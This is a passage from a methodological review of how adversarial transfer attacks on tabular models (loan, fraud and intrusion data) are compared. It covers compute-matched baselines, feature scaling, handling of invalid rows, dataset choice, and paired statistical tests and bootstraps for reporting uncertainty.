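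The same problem is worse on tables, where the attacks may not have comparable steps. A CAPGD step computes one gradient for each row, whereas a MOEVA generation evaluates a population of altered copies. CAA runs longer than CAPGD alone because it adds the MOEVA search, so a fairer baseline would give CAPGD extra random restarts until it had used as much time as CAA. Running time depends on hardware and code quality, so it helps to also report how often each attack evaluated the source model.

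### When more steps make transfer worse

Running an attack for longer doesn't always improve transfer. Wang and colleagues found that an image attack with momentum transferred best at an intermediate step and less well after it. Suya and colleagues saw the same pattern against an adversarially trained target, where success peaked after about ten steps while the loss on the source models kept rising. An attacker therefore can't use a high source loss to decide when to stop.

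Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting. An attack with many steps can build a perturbation whose parts work only in combination, and that combination may fool only the source model. Whatever the cause, comparing attacks at the same number of steps may measure one at its peak transferability and another long past it.

To compare attacks at their best, Wang and colleagues ran each for 100 steps and chose the step by leave-one-out validation. For image i, they used the step

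tᵢ = the t that maximises the share of the other images that fool the target after t steps,

and then checked whether image i fooled the target at that step. An image's own result therefore never influences the step chosen for it. This prevents the researcher from picking each image's luckiest step, which would inflate the success rate.

The method still relies on the target's predictions for all the other images. With 1,000 rows and 100 steps, it needs up to 100,000 predictions from the target, which a lender's applicant can't obtain. The result is best read as what the attack could achieve if someone told the attacker when to stop. The applicant could choose the step by training a second model of her own as a stand-in for the lender's. An experiment meant to represent her should choose the step the same way.

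### Which claims changed in TA-Bench

TA-Bench, a benchmark by Li and colleagues, tests more than 30 image attacks in the same way. Every iterative attack runs for 100 steps with the same perturbation budget and step size. Each of ten models serves as the source in turn, with the other nine as targets.

Some of the methods had gained their advantage from extra computation. VT, for example, computes 20 gradients at every step, on copies of the image with random noise, while the attacks it had beaten compute one. Li and colleagues built a plain attack that averages the same number of gradients over noisy copies without VT's own innovation, and it transferred better than VT. Baselines matched in the same way also beat two other methods, TAIG and IR.

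Even a comparison that handles sizes and steps carefully can mislead if the attacks differ in how much they compute per step. Wang and colleagues proposed the IR attack in the same paper as the leave-one-out method. IR penalises combinations of pixels that work only together, and for one pair of models it raised the success rate from 37.6 to 63.0 percent. It estimates that penalty from 32 random groups of image patches at every step, so when it was compared with ordinary PGD at 100 steps each, IR used far more computation.

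The choice of optimiser also affected how attacks ranked. Many researchers had tested a new idea by adding it to I-FGSM, a basic method that repeats the fast gradient sign step. Li and colleagues searched for a stronger optimiser and chose one that combines momentum with added noise, random resizing, shifting, and leaving out parts of the perturbation. The next table shows the target models' average accuracy with each optimiser, so lower figures mean a stronger attack.

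| Source models | Method added to the optimiser | I-FGSM | Stronger optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten | none | 91.6% | 42.4% |
| Average of ten | NAA | 72.7% | 42.6% |
| Average of ten | FIA | 80.1% | 54.1% |
| ResNet-50 | none | 87.8% | 35.7% |
| ResNet-50 | RFA | 47.5% | 43.0% |
| ResNet-50 | MoreBayesian | 63.4% | 27.1% |

NAA and FIA attack a network's intermediate features instead of its final output. NAA lowers accuracy by 19 points with I-FGSM, but with the stronger optimiser it gives no improvement and FIA weakens the attack. RFA uses an adversarially trained source model, while MoreBayesian fine-tunes the source to behave like a range of possible models. RFA works better than MoreBayesian with I-FGSM, but with the stronger optimiser RFA is worse than an ordinary source and MoreBayesian is clearly the best. A few other methods, including SGM, kept their advantage with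 both optimisers.

Researchers can use the same tests to compare attacks on tabular data. A new attack should beat a baseline that uses the same computation per step, and it should still help when added to a strong optimiser. Rankings from image studies are a poor guide. Resizing and shifting don't apply to a table row such as a loan application, although an attacker could average gradients over copies with small changes to the numeric columns, or omit the perturbation to a random column at each step. Suya and colleagues say there is little evidence that image results show which attack to adapt for another domain, such as malware.

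### Settings chosen on the target

Most attacks have settings, such as the step size, the number of steps or the weight of a penalty. If a researcher tries many settings on the target and reports only the best result, that result is partly luck. If 20 settings all have a true transfer rate of 30 percent and each is tested on its own 100 rows, the best will show about 39 percent on average. Testing all 20 on the same rows usually reduces the inflation, but the best setting may also suit only that target.

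A comparison may mislead if the paper uses a different setting for each target, or reports a "best" step or layer, without mentioning a validation set. It may also mislead if the paper carefully tunes the new attack's settings but runs older attacks on their defaults.

Tuning on separate validation rows solves only part of the problem, because the attack can still adapt to the target model. Li and colleagues tuned the attacks on 500 images that they didn't use for testing, but they measured success during tuning on the same ten models they attacked in the main results. When they repeated the test on 15 other models, most conclusions held, but a different combination of attack and source came first. With tabular data, researchers should tune on separate rows against separate stand-in models, allow each attack the same number of trials, and fix the settings before attacking the real target.

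### Information that only one attack has

An attack may look blind, meaning that it needs no access to the target, and still use information from inside the target. For example, Mathov and colleagues' second version chooses features by their importance in the target model. The clearest sign is that the researchers make a new set of adversarial examples for each target, because a blind attack produces one set that can be tried on every target. Researchers can correct this by computing the importances on the attacker's own models, as Itzhakev and colleagues did, or by labeling the result as an attack with partial access and giving the other attacks the same information.

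An older attack may also lose because nobody gave it the resources the new one has. Suya and colleagues re-examined ODS-RGF, an image attack that queries the target and uses gradients from source models to choose what to try next. Its developers had compared it with Square Attack, which makes random changes and uses no source models. Suya's team gave Square Attack the same four source models in the simplest way they could. Their combination, Hybrid-Square, first tried transferred examples, then ran Square Attack only on the images where transfer had failed.

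| Attack | Uses source models | Success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | no | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | yes | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Hybrid-Square | yes | 100% | 117 |

ODS-RGF needs about half as many queries as the original Square Attack, but more than ten times as many as Hybrid-Square. Most of the saving came from having access to source models, and ODS-RGF used them less well than Hybrid-Square, a simple combination of older methods.

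A reader can detect this kind of mismatch by asking four questions about each attack, based on Suya and colleagues' classification of attacks: whether the attacker can query the target, whether the target returns scores or only a label, how closely the attacker's data resemble the target's training data, and how much data the attacker has. If the answers differ between two attacks in the same table, the one with the advantage should also be compared with an older attack that has the same access and data.

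### Repair for one attack only

Repair can make a comparison of attacks on tabular data unfair, a problem that photographs don't have. On a dataset with exact rules, an attack that repairs its rows to satisfy them will usually beat one that doesn't, however good their searches are. Suppose that, from 1,000 loans, an old attack produces 5 valid transferred examples without repair and 400 with it, while a new attack produces 10 without repair and 420 with it. A researcher who repairs only the new attack's rows will report 420 successes against 5. Only 20 of those 415 extra successes come from the new search, because the old attack would have gained the other 395 from repair.

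A reader should be suspicious when the older attacks have high success before a validity check and almost none after it, or when only the new attack's description mentions rounding and recalculated columns. Running every attack both with and without the same repair corrects the problem. If the new attack builds the rules into its search and can't run without them, the older attacks should at least get the best available repair.

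An attack should also repair each row before checking whether the row fools the source model, and continue if it does not. DeepFool may push a row across the source's boundary by setting the number of open accounts to 9.3, but rounding to 9 could move it back. PGD usually moves rows further past the boundary, so it would lose fewer examples to the same rounding. If the researcher repairs rows only at the end, attacks that make minimal changes will look worse than they are.

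### Queries left out of the count

Researchers often call both transfer attacks and query attacks "black-box" and compare them in a table that lists success rates but not the number of queries. A query attack may send the target model thousands of trial versions of an example. For a borrower who can apply only once, an attack with 90 percent success after 10,000 queries may be useless, while a transferred example with 30 percent success may still be worth trying.

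Some queries are easy to miss. If a researcher makes examples on eight source models and counts a row as a success when any of the eight examples fools the target, an attacker may have to submit up to eight applications per row to match that result. The count should also include queries used to get labels for training a source model or predictions for choosing settings. How much these queries matter depends on how many rows the attacker wants to change. Using 800 queries to train a source model adds 0.8 queries per row for a fraudster with 1,000 payments, but 800 for a borrower with one loan.

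An average can hide most of the variation between rows. For example, Hybrid-Square could average 117 queries if 90 of 100 images fooled the target at the first attempt and the other ten needed about 1,160 queries each. A plot of the share of rows fooled against the number of submissions, starting at one, is more informative. A transfer attack appears on it as a single point at one submission, and the plot shows how many queries another attack needs to fool a larger share of rows.

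Square Attack, a query attack, starts with a random change made before it gets any feedback from the model. Against one image model, this first query succeeded on about 35 percent of images. Comparisons with query attacks therefore need a random control too.

The order can change again when local computing time matters more than the number of queries. When the target returned only labels, Suya and colleagues found that an attack based on Bayesian optimisation, which models the results so far to choose each new query, needed fewer queries than RayS, a simpler search. But RayS succeeded far more often in the same running time. An attacker facing a fraud detector that blocks an account after a few odd payments would do better with Bayesian optimisation, while one with a copy of the detector on her own computer would do better with RayS.

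## How do datasets, preprocessing and the choice of models change the result?

Even when researchers match two attacks in perturbation size, running time and information, the result can still depend on how they scaled the columns, handled invalid rows, and chose the models and datasets. These decisions affect every attack in a study, so comparing the attacks with one another won't reveal their influence.

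### What a budget buys after scaling

A perturbation budget applies to scaled features, and two scaling methods are common. Min-max scaling subtracts the smallest value in the training data and divides by the range, so every training value lies between 0 and 1. Standardisation subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation.

Suppose a lender has records of 10,000 applicants whose incomes range from zero to $150,000, with a mean of $65,000 and a standard deviation of $30,000. The table shows how much an attacker can change an income if she uses an L2 budget of 0.1 on that feature alone. The second row includes one more applicant, who earns $1.5 million.

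| Training data | Min-max scaling | Standardisation |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 applicants | $15,000 | $3,000 |
| The same applicants and one earning $1.5 million | $150,000 | $3,325 |

On the original data, a budget of 0.1 allows income to change by $15,000 under min-max scaling and $3,000 under standardisation. The extra applicant raises the min-max limit to $150,000, so a borrower who earns $42,000 could claim $192,000, more than any of the first 10,000 applicants earned. Accidentally adding a zero to the highest income would have the same effect. Standardisation is less affected here mainly because there are so many other rows. With 100 original applicants instead of 10,000, the extra applicant would raise the limit under standardisation from $3,000 to about $14,500.

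Scaling also changes which features an attack alters. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the source's score for feature i in original units, and let sᵢ be the number of original units in one scaled unit. An L2 attack on a linear score changes the feature, in original units, by

ε sᵢ² gᵢ / √(Σ sⱼ² gⱼ²).

The scale appears squared because a wider scale makes the feature look more influential and also makes each scaled step larger. Suppose income and loan amount have equal gradients in scaled units, so the attack changes each by 0.071. If an outlier stretches the income range tenfold, the attack changes income by 0.0995 and the loan amount by only 0.010. An example that would have fooled a target through the loan amount may now fail, although neither model's predictions have changed. Retraining on the rescaled column would probably change a neural network as well, but it would barely change a decision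 tree, whose splits depend on the order of the values.

For these reasons, two budgets with the same number can't be compared directly. Zeng and colleagues standardise the numeric columns and let every column move by 0.1. Their version of LCLD has 188 columns after encoding, so the total L2 change can reach 0.1 × √188, or about 1.37. They describe this as a stress test, not an estimate of what the changes would cost a fraudster.

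Their budget also prevents any valid change of category. The one-hot column for the original category can fall only from 1 to 0.9, and another can rise only from 0 to 0.1. Their repair then sets the largest value to 1, which always restores the original category. On Sparkov, a simulated dataset of card payments, the repaired attack produced an average of only 17 feasible flips. A budget large enough to change a category might have produced more.

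### Invalid rows can reverse a ranking

Zeng and colleagues also tested whether the treatment of invalid rows changes which model looks most robust. They ran Square Attack, which only needs to query the model, on a neural network, XGBoost, and an ensemble that averages the predictions of those two models and a logistic regression. The table gives each model's PR-AUC on the IEEE-CIS card payment data.

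| Model | Invalid rows counted | Invalid rows filtered out |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.109 | 0.432 |
| Ensemble | 0.063 | 0.516 |
| XGBoost | 0.037 | 0.548 |

Removing invalid rows reverses the ranking of the models, moving XGBoost from no better than guessing to first place. Guessing would score about 0.035, because about 3.5 percent of these payments are fraudulent.

Neither column shows which model best withstands valid attacks. As with the gradient attack, filtering returns the neural network almost exactly to its score on unaltered payments, so the second column is probably close to a ranking of the models on ordinary payments. When Zeng and colleagues tested models under a protocol that enforced the categorical rules and froze the immutable features, the neural network scored 0.412 on IEEE-CIS and the ensemble 0.030. That would put the network ahead again, but the comparison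 calls for caution because the ensemble contains XGBoost, which has no gradients for their main attack to use.

The reversal also depends on the dataset. On LCLD, XGBoost leads when invalid rows are included, but the ensemble leads by 0.367 to 0.360 after filtering. On Sparkov, XGBoost leads before and after filtering.

All of these are direct attacks, but a transfer table carries the same risk. Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 examples from one source on two targets, and 700 of the examples break a rule:

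| Target | Fooled by invalid rows | Fooled by valid rows | Success, all rows | Success, valid rows only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 100 of 700 | 150 of 300 | 25% | 50% |
| Random forest | 500 of 700 | 60 of 300 | 56% | 20% |

The forest looks weaker when all rows are counted than when only valid rows are. This could happen if some of its splits lie just above zero, where an invalid row with 0.1 in its Visa column would cross them. Source models can also change rank, because attacks on some of them produce more invalid rows than attacks on others.

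A researcher can't correct for this with a fixed adjustment. *Tabular Bench* (Simonetto et al.) found no relation between robustness to attacks that ignore the rules and robustness to attacks that obey them in normally trained networks. It found a linear relation only for STG, TabTransformer and VIME, after adversarial training with added synthetic data.

Silva and colleagues propose a compromise that gives less weight to results from implausible rows. Their distance combines the scaled change in the numeric features with the number of one-hot columns that differ. Results keep full weight up to a threshold T, which equals two for each categorical feature plus the absolute medians of the numeric features. At a distance D far beyond the threshold, the weight falls to

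T / (20(D − 1.5T)).

One test used a CatBoost intrusion detector with two numeric and two categorical features. HopSkipJump changed 81.8 percent of the predictions when it ignored the column types, but the rows it produced had a distance of about 147, above the threshold of 4.03. Their weight was therefore about 0.0014, which reduced the rate to 0.12 percent. A version that repaired its rows changed 42.9 percent of the predictions and kept full weight.

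The weighting penalises absurd rows, but the result still depends on preprocessing. Four of the threshold's 4.03 units come from the two categorical features, so an example can change both a connection's protocol and its state and still count in full. The weighted rate also doesn't measure how many rows would get past a defender, because it counts an invalid row as a fraction, while a system that checks its inputs would reject the whole row.

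### The choice of targets

Choosing target models with similar accuracy on clean data doesn't make them interchangeable, because they may still differ greatly under attack. The five normally trained networks in *Tabular Bench* detect between 92.5 and 94.4 percent of the phishing addresses in the URL dataset without an attack, but between 8.9 and 58.0 percent under a direct attack.

The choice of models matters just as much for transfer. In Djilani and colleagues' results on WIDS, adversarial examples made on TabPFN did substantial damage to TabNet and the tree ensembles but hardly any to RLN, STG, TabTransformer and VIME. A researcher's conclusion about how dangerous TabPFN is as a source would therefore depend on which of these targets they tested.

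Testing more models can also change which target looks hardest to fool. In *Constrained Adaptive Attacks*, Simonetto and colleagues tested RLN, TabTransformer and VIME. Among the normally trained models, VIME kept the highest recall under transferred attacks on both LCLD and URL, whatever data the attacker had. Djilani and colleagues later added STG and five other models. On LCLD, STG detected 63.7 percent of defaulters when attacked with examples made on RLN, while TabTransformer detected 14.1 percent and VIME 7.9 percent.

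Averages over a small pool have another problem, because a model's own examples don't count as transfer and each target therefore faces a different set of sources. Suppose Djilani and colleagues had tested only RLN, VIME and TabPFN on LCLD:

| Source | Recall of VIME | Recall of TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| RLN | 7.9% | 19.9% |
| VIME | – | 9.9% |
| TabPFN | 47.5% | – |
| Average | 27.7% | 14.9% |

VIME's average is higher than TabPFN's only because it excludes VIME's own examples, which are very effective against TabPFN. On RLN's examples, the only ones used against both models, TabPFN detects more than twice as many defaulters as VIME. A fair comparison of two target models uses only examples from source models that were used to attack both.

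A single model also represents its family poorly. Simonetto and colleagues chose their three networks to represent three approaches: data encoding, specialised transformer architectures, and regularisation. *Tabular Bench* classifies both TabTransformer and TabNet as transformer-based, yet under a direct attack on WIDS, TabTransformer detects 45.9 percent of deaths and TabNet only 5.3 percent.

### How a claim about TabTransformer spread

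Basuki and Kurniasih (2026) argue in *Boundary-Seeking GAN-Augmented TabTransformer for Adversarially Robust Intrusion Detection* that TabTransformer suits intrusion detection partly because it resists transferred adversarial examples. They cite Djilani and colleagues for the claim that these examples "transfer least effectively to TabTransformer" compared with random forests, XGBoost and other tabular classifiers. They suggest that the model's attention mechanism protects it.

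The cited results don't support such a general claim. On LCLD, RLN's examples leave TabTransformer with lower recall than STG, TabPFN or TabICL. On URL, they reduce its recall to 13.9 percent, far below the random forest's 76.3 percent and XGBoost's 57.0 percent. The claim fits WIDS better, since TabPFN's examples hurt the tree ensembles much more than they hurt TabTransformer, but those examples also barely affected RLN, STG and VIME.

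Djilani and colleagues write that examples made on foundation models transfer less well to deep tabular networks than to random forests and XGBoost. That statement covers only one kind of source and refers to deep networks in general, so it does not single out TabTransformer. Attention is also a doubtful explanation, because TabNet uses it too, and TabPFN's examples reduced TabNet's recall on WIDS more than any other target's.

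In their own experiment, Basuki and Kurniasih trained a generative network to produce synthetic attack traffic, then measured how much each detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, changed on that traffic. This doesn't test transfer between classifiers. Without synthetic rows in the training data, the scores of all five detectors, including TabTransformer, fell to zero. After training on rows from the generator, TabTransformer scored 24.75 percent higher on synthetic botnet traffic than on real botnet traffic, while a decision tree scored 3.52 percent higher.

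Basuki and Kurniasih interpret TabTransformer's larger gain as better generalisation, but it may only reflect a lower starting point. TabTransformer's F1 score on real botnet traffic was 0.59, whereas a model that started at 0.95 could gain at most about 5 percent. Using the same kind of generated traffic for training and testing also favours the trained detectors. They recommend that future tests use an independent generator or a standard attack such as PGD.

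### Which datasets researchers use

*Tabular Bench* offers researchers a common set of datasets and models. Simonetto and colleagues looked for public, real-world datasets with two classes and known relationships between features, and found only five: CTU, LCLD, URL, WIDS and a malware dataset with 17,584 rows and 24,222 features. The benchmark supplies the domain constraints in a form that software can check, along with 70 trained models for each dataset. The models cover five architectures, each with and without adversarial training, and with either no synthetic training data or one of six kinds. Researchers can therefore measure transfer between many models without training any themselves.

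Sharing models makes studies easier to compare but less independent. Djilani and colleagues took their conventional models from *Tabular Bench*, so any quirk from the training of its RLN would also affect their transfer results. If both studies find RLN fragile, that is weaker evidence about the architecture than if each study had trained its own RLN.

The choice of models can also rule out some datasets. TabPFN v2 and TabICL accept at most 500 features, so Djilani and colleagues had to leave out CTU, which has 756, and the malware table. In the 2023 experiments, transferred examples did not lower any target's recall on CTU. On the malware table, all five normally trained networks still detected at least 93 percent of malicious programs under a direct attack. Excluding these two datasets probably makes transfer look more effective than it would across all five.

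Most research on tabular attacks doesn't use a common set of datasets. Dyrmishi and colleagues found 61 datasets in the 53 studies they reviewed, and only five appeared in more than four studies. More than half appeared in just one study, although the review gives the number as 32 in one place and 34 in another. Twelve studies used a single dataset and 22 used two. Only 15 of the 53 studies tested transfer.

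Some of the datasets also have no plausible attacker. One is a 1936 dataset of iris flower measurements, and another contains wine ratings. Dyrmishi and colleagues accept them as simple tests of a method but not as evidence about practical robustness. The review lists public code for only 21 of 61 attacks, so other researchers often can't rerun an attack on a more suitable dataset. These counts cover only studies that proposed new attacks, because the review excluded those that only evaluated existing ones.

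Datasets with the same name can differ between studies. Dyrmishi and colleagues warn that each study's preprocessing can change the number and type of features. For the Lending Club loans, *Tabular Bench* has 28 features, while *FraudBench* starts with 63 and has 188 columns after encoding.

Subsampling can leave too few rows of the critical class. Zeng and colleagues use a tenth of each dataset and set aside a fifth of that for testing. Only 0.17 percent of the card payments in CCFD are fraudulent, so the test set contains about ten frauds. Over three seeds, the standard deviation of the neural network's PR-AUC without an attack was 0.189 on CCFD and 0.003 on LCLD, where the test set contains about 5,400 defaulters. Most columns in CCFD are also anonymised as mixtures of the original ones, so researchers have no meaningful domain rules to check.

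### What an average over datasets hides

The next table gives the recall of the five normally trained networks in *Tabular Bench* under direct attack. The averages in the last row are calculated from the published figures.

| Dataset | TabTransformer | RLN | VIME | STG | TabNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTU | 95.3 | 94.1 | 40.8 | 95.3 | 0.0 |
| LCLD | 7.9 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 53.6 | 0.4 |
| Malware | 94.0 | 94.0 | 95.0 | 93.0 | 97.0 |
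| URL | 8.9 | 10.8 | 49.5 | 58.0 | 11.0 |
| WIDS | 45.9 | 60.9 | 50.3 | 50.3 | 5.3 |
| Average | 50.4 | 52.0 | 47.6 | 70.0 | 22.7 |

STG has the best average by 18 points, but a hospital would do better with RLN, which detects 60.9 percent of deaths on WIDS, compared with 50.3 percent for STG. TabTransformer has a higher average than VIME only because of CTU. VIME does better on three of the five datasets, and without CTU it averages 49.3 percent, compared with 39.2 percent for TabTransformer.

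Averages over transfer results hide similar reversals. Across LCLD, URL and WIDS, examples made on RLN lower the other models' recall by an average of 31 points, and examples made on TabICL lower it by 18, but on WIDS alone TabICL is the stronger source. RLN has the higher average because transferred attacks cause much larger falls on LCLD and URL than on WIDS. Averaging each source's rank instead would weight the datasets equally, but it would treat a one-point difference the same as a twenty-point one.

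Averaging over attacks can be just as misleading. Silva and colleagues score their CatBoost detector's robustness out of 100, first averaging over all the attacks and then using only the most effective ones. With attacks suited to tabular data, the average score is 65 and the worst-case score is 13. One of these attacks, which estimates gradients from queries, changed no predictions, so including it raised the average. With attacks that ignored the column types, the scores rose to 83 and 73, because the weighting discounted nearly all of their successes. Someone who ran only those attacks would consider the detector robust, although the most effective attack suited to tabular data changed 89.2 percent of its predictions.

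## How should a transfer experiment be designed and its uncertainty reported?

Suppose a research team wants to know which of two attacks, A and B, transfers better from a neural network to XGBoost on the LCLD loans. They could train one model of each kind, run both attacks on 1,000 defaulters and count the successes against XGBoost. If A did better, that result would hold for those two trained models, but retraining either one might erase A's lead. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes claims about one trained language model from claims about the procedure that produced it. The experiment below is designed to support a claim about the procedure.

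### The attacker and the data

The team first writes down what the attacker has. In this experiment, she has loans from the same lender but none of the target's training rows. She knows the columns and the domain constraints, computes each example on a single network, and submits it once. Itzhakev and colleagues also allow one submission per transferred example, and *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* also rules out combining several source models. Suya and colleagues add pretrained models that anyone can download, which for tabular data now include TabPFN and TabICL.

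The team also decides in advance to measure the difference between the two attacks' unconditional transfer rates at one budget, averaged over newly trained source and target models.

LCLD has about 1.2 million loans, enough to give every model its own training data:

| Loans | Use |
|---|---|
| 500,000 | five lots of 100,000, one for each source network |
| 100,000 | tuning the attacks |
| 500,000 | five lots of 100,000, one for each XGBoost target |
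| 100,000 | rows to attack |

The team splits the loans before rebalancing or duplicating any rows, so no copy of a lender's loan ends up in the attacker's data. Using separate lots of loans for each repetition also keeps the repetitions independent. Two random samples of 100,000 from the same 500,000 loans would share about 20,000, and models trained on them would probably differ less than models trained on separate data.

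Smaller subsets can still work. Demontis and colleagues found that attacks from smooth source models trained on only 20 percent of the data transferred about as well. But WIDS is too small to divide into this many subsets. For such cases, *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) recommends drawing each training set with replacement and testing on the rows left out, about 37 percent of the data. A transfer experiment would do this separately for the attacker's and the defender's patients, then attack only rows that neither model had trained on.

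### Training, tuning and recording

The team trains the five networks and five XGBoost models, each on its own lot of loans and with a new random seed. They train another network and some stand-in XGBoost models on the tuning loans, and use these to choose each attack's settings.

Next they pick 1,000 defaulters at random from those whom all ten models detect before the attack. Both attacks alter these rows on each of the five networks, using the same size of change and the same computing time. The same program then repairs and checks every row, and any row that still breaks a rule counts as a failure. Each attack produces 5,000 examples, and testing each example on five targets gives 25,000 outcomes per attack.

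The team publishes every outcome, along with the row, source, target, attack and seed, both models' scores before and after the attack, the size of the change, and whether the row was valid. Readers can then apply a different threshold or measure and settle small discrepancies. For example, the paper by Djilani and colleagues gives TabPFN's recall on LCLD under attack as 8.5 percent in the introduction but 9.2 percent in the results table.

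Row-level outcomes also show whether the same applicants fool every target, which an average transfer rate does not. A rate of 40 percent could mean that the same 400 of 1,000 defaulters fool all five targets, or that every defaulter fools two of the five. Success depends on the applicant in the first case and on chance details of how the lender's model was trained in the second.

In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, Katzir and Elovici (2021) trained 100 target networks on handwritten digits, varying only the random starting weights. They made 100 adversarial examples from each of 1,000 images and recorded the share of targets that each example fooled. This share had a standard deviation of 0.18 across all the examples, but only 0.02, on average, among examples made from the same image. Success therefore depended much more on the image than on which of the 100 changes they applied.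 Their attack stays close to the source model's decision boundary, so stronger attacks may behave differently. Still, the result suggests that attacking new rows is more informative than attacking the same rows again with new seeds.

### Five sources of variation

| What changes | How to repeat it | What the repetition tests |
|---|---|---|
| Rows | attack other defaulters | whether the result holds for other applicants |
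| Attack seed | restart the attack at random | how much luck the search involves |
| Source training | train a new network on new loans | whether another attacker would do as well |
| Target training | train a new XGBoost model on new loans | whether another version of the lender's model would be as vulnerable |
| Dataset | repeat everything on another table | whether the result extends beyond these loans |

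Most published error bars come from varying only the attack seed. In Djilani and colleagues' results, for example, the average of five runs has a standard error of at most 0.9 points, but that does not show how a newly trained RLN would perform.

The researchers also selected their models rather than drawing them at random. They tuned the conventional models with 100 rounds of hyperparameter search. For the foundation models, they sampled contexts with ten seeds, with and without rebalancing, and kept the seed that scored best on validation data. A context chosen this way may be easier or harder to attack than a typical one.

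Bouthillier and colleagues compared several sources of variation on five machine learning tasks, changing one at a time. Drawing new data caused the most variation in test performance. New starting weights usually caused less than half as much variance, and repeating the hyperparameter search caused about as much as new weights. They didn't measure transfer, where the proportions may differ, but their result is a good reason to give each source network new loans as well as a new seed.

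### Comparing the attacks on the same rows

Take the first network and the first XGBoost model. Attack A fools the target on 420 of the 1,000 rows and attack B on 380. If these were two independent samples, the test would be

z = (0.42 − 0.38) / √(0.40 × 0.60 × 2/1,000) = 1.83,

which falls short of the usual 5 percent threshold of 1.96.

But both attacks altered the same rows, and the test should use that:

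| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 330 | 90 |
| A fails | 50 | 530 |

The 860 rows on which both attacks succeeded or both failed don't help to separate them. If the attacks were equally good, the other 140 rows would split about evenly, 70 to each. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split departs from that:

(90 − 50)² / (90 + 50) = 11.4.

The 5 percent threshold is 3.84, and a result this extreme would occur by chance about 7 times in 10,000. The 95 percent interval for A's lead runs from 1.7 to 6.3 points.

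Pairing makes the test more sensitive because some defaulters are easy for both attacks and others are hard for both. If two papers publish only their totals, 420 and 380, readers can run only the less sensitive unpaired test.

### Why a small p-value may not survive retraining

McNemar's test treats the two trained models as fixed, so it doesn't account for variation from retraining. Suppose attack A's rate has a standard deviation of 10 points across retrainings of the source network. This is plausible but perhaps high. When Djilani and colleagues gave the source new loans as context, the standard deviation on LCLD was 10.1 points for TabPFN and 2.7 for TabICL. With five source networks, the standard error of A's average rate is 10/√5, or about 4.5 points. Attacking more rows on the same five networks would not reduce it.

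Some of this variation cancels when both attacks use the same networks. The next table gives invented results for all five, tested on one XGBoost model:

| Source network | A's rate | B's rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 38% | 4 |
| 2 | 28% | 31% | −3 |
| 3 | 56% | 47% | 9 |
| 4 | 44% | 45% | −1 |
| 5 | 40% | 34% | 6 |
| Average | 42% | 39% | 3 |
| Standard deviation | 10.0 | 6.9 | 4.9 |
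| Standard error | 4.5 | 3.1 | 2.2 |

The difference has a standard error of 2.2 points, about half that of A's own rate. With only five networks, the 95 percent interval extends 2.78 standard errors on each side (from the t distribution), so it runs from −3.1 to 9.1 points. Because the interval includes zero, the team can't say which attack is better for a newly trained network, although the first network alone gave a very small p-value and the second alone showed B ahead.

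Pooling the outcomes makes the error worse. If all 25 pairs of models gave the same counts as the first pair, a single McNemar test on the 25,000 outcomes would give a statistic of 286 instead of 11.4. That test would treat 1,000 defaulters as 25,000 and would not account for the outcomes coming from only ten models.

An attacker who trains a single network is subject to the full 10-point standard deviation between sources. The 4.5-point standard error measures the uncertainty in the average over many such attackers, so a paper should report both.

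### A bootstrap over models and rows

The interval from −3.1 to 9.1 allows for new source networks, but it treats the 1,000 defaulters and the XGBoost model as fixed. A bootstrap can cover all three. It imitates a repetition of the experiment by drawing from the existing results with replacement, so some rows or models appear twice and others drop out. Sellam and colleagues' version, the Multi-Bootstrap, resamples models and test examples together. For this experiment it would work as follows:

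1. Draw 1,000 rows with replacement from the 1,000 attacked rows.
2. Draw five source networks and five XGBoost targets in the same way.
3. Calculate both attacks' success rates over the drawn rows and pairs of models, and record A's rate minus B's.
4. Repeat at least 1,000 times, and take the middle 95 percent of the recorded differences as the interval.

Both attacks must use the same draws to keep the benefit of pairing. If the team ran several attack seeds, they average the results across seeds within each combination of row, source and target. Sellam and colleagues' proof covers one set of models and one set of examples, so it does not extend to drawing targets as a third dimension.

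Their own results show that leaving a source of variation out of the resampling can make an inconclusive result look clear. They compared two ways of reducing gender bias in a language model, using 25 trained copies for each method and a bias score based on 60 occupations. Resampling only the models gave a p-value of 0.005, resampling only the occupations gave 0.053, and resampling both gave 0.132.

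The bootstrap needs a fair number of models, because its proof assumes large samples of both models and examples. Resampling only the five differences in the table gives an interval from −0.8 to 6.8, much narrower than the t interval from −3.1 to 9.1. Five networks seldom cover the full range of results that retraining can produce, and the bootstrap can only reuse the observed values. With so few models, the team should report the individual results and the t interval alongside the bootstrap.

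What to resample depends on the claim. A bank testing its one production model should keep that target fixed and resample rows and sources. A team comparing two source architectures, such as RLN and TabPFN, has no natural way to pair the trained sources, so it would draw sources separately for each architecture but use the same rows and targets for both.

### Many pairs and several datasets

If the team extended the comparison to all nine models in Djilani and colleagues' study, they would have 72 ordered pairs of different source and target models. Testing A against B on each pair at the 5 percent level would produce 3.6 false alarms on average if the attacks were equally good on every pair. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05/72, or 0.00069. The McNemar result above has a p-value of 0.00072 and would narrowly miss this threshold.

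The correction is still valid when tests share rows and models, but it can be stricter than necessary. By choosing one main comparison beforehand, the team avoids most of the problem and can present the other pairs as exploratory, as long as it reports all of them.

Adding datasets is harder. Demšar recommended the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between two methods across datasets and treats each dataset as one observation. With five datasets, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/2⁵, or 0.0625, so Attack A could win on all five datasets in *Tabular Bench* and the result would still not be significant at the 5 percent level. With six wins on six datasets, the p-value would be 0.031.

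Dror and colleagues instead proposed accepting a method only if it improves results on every dataset, after correcting for multiple comparisons. This rule works better for three to five datasets, but the correction becomes severe when there are many. The rule also suits transfer on tabular data, where results can reverse from one dataset to the next. Even if method A does better on every dataset, the conclusion applies only to those datasets, because researchers don't choose them at random from all the tables that lenders and hospitals hold.

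### When only a few retrained models are affordable

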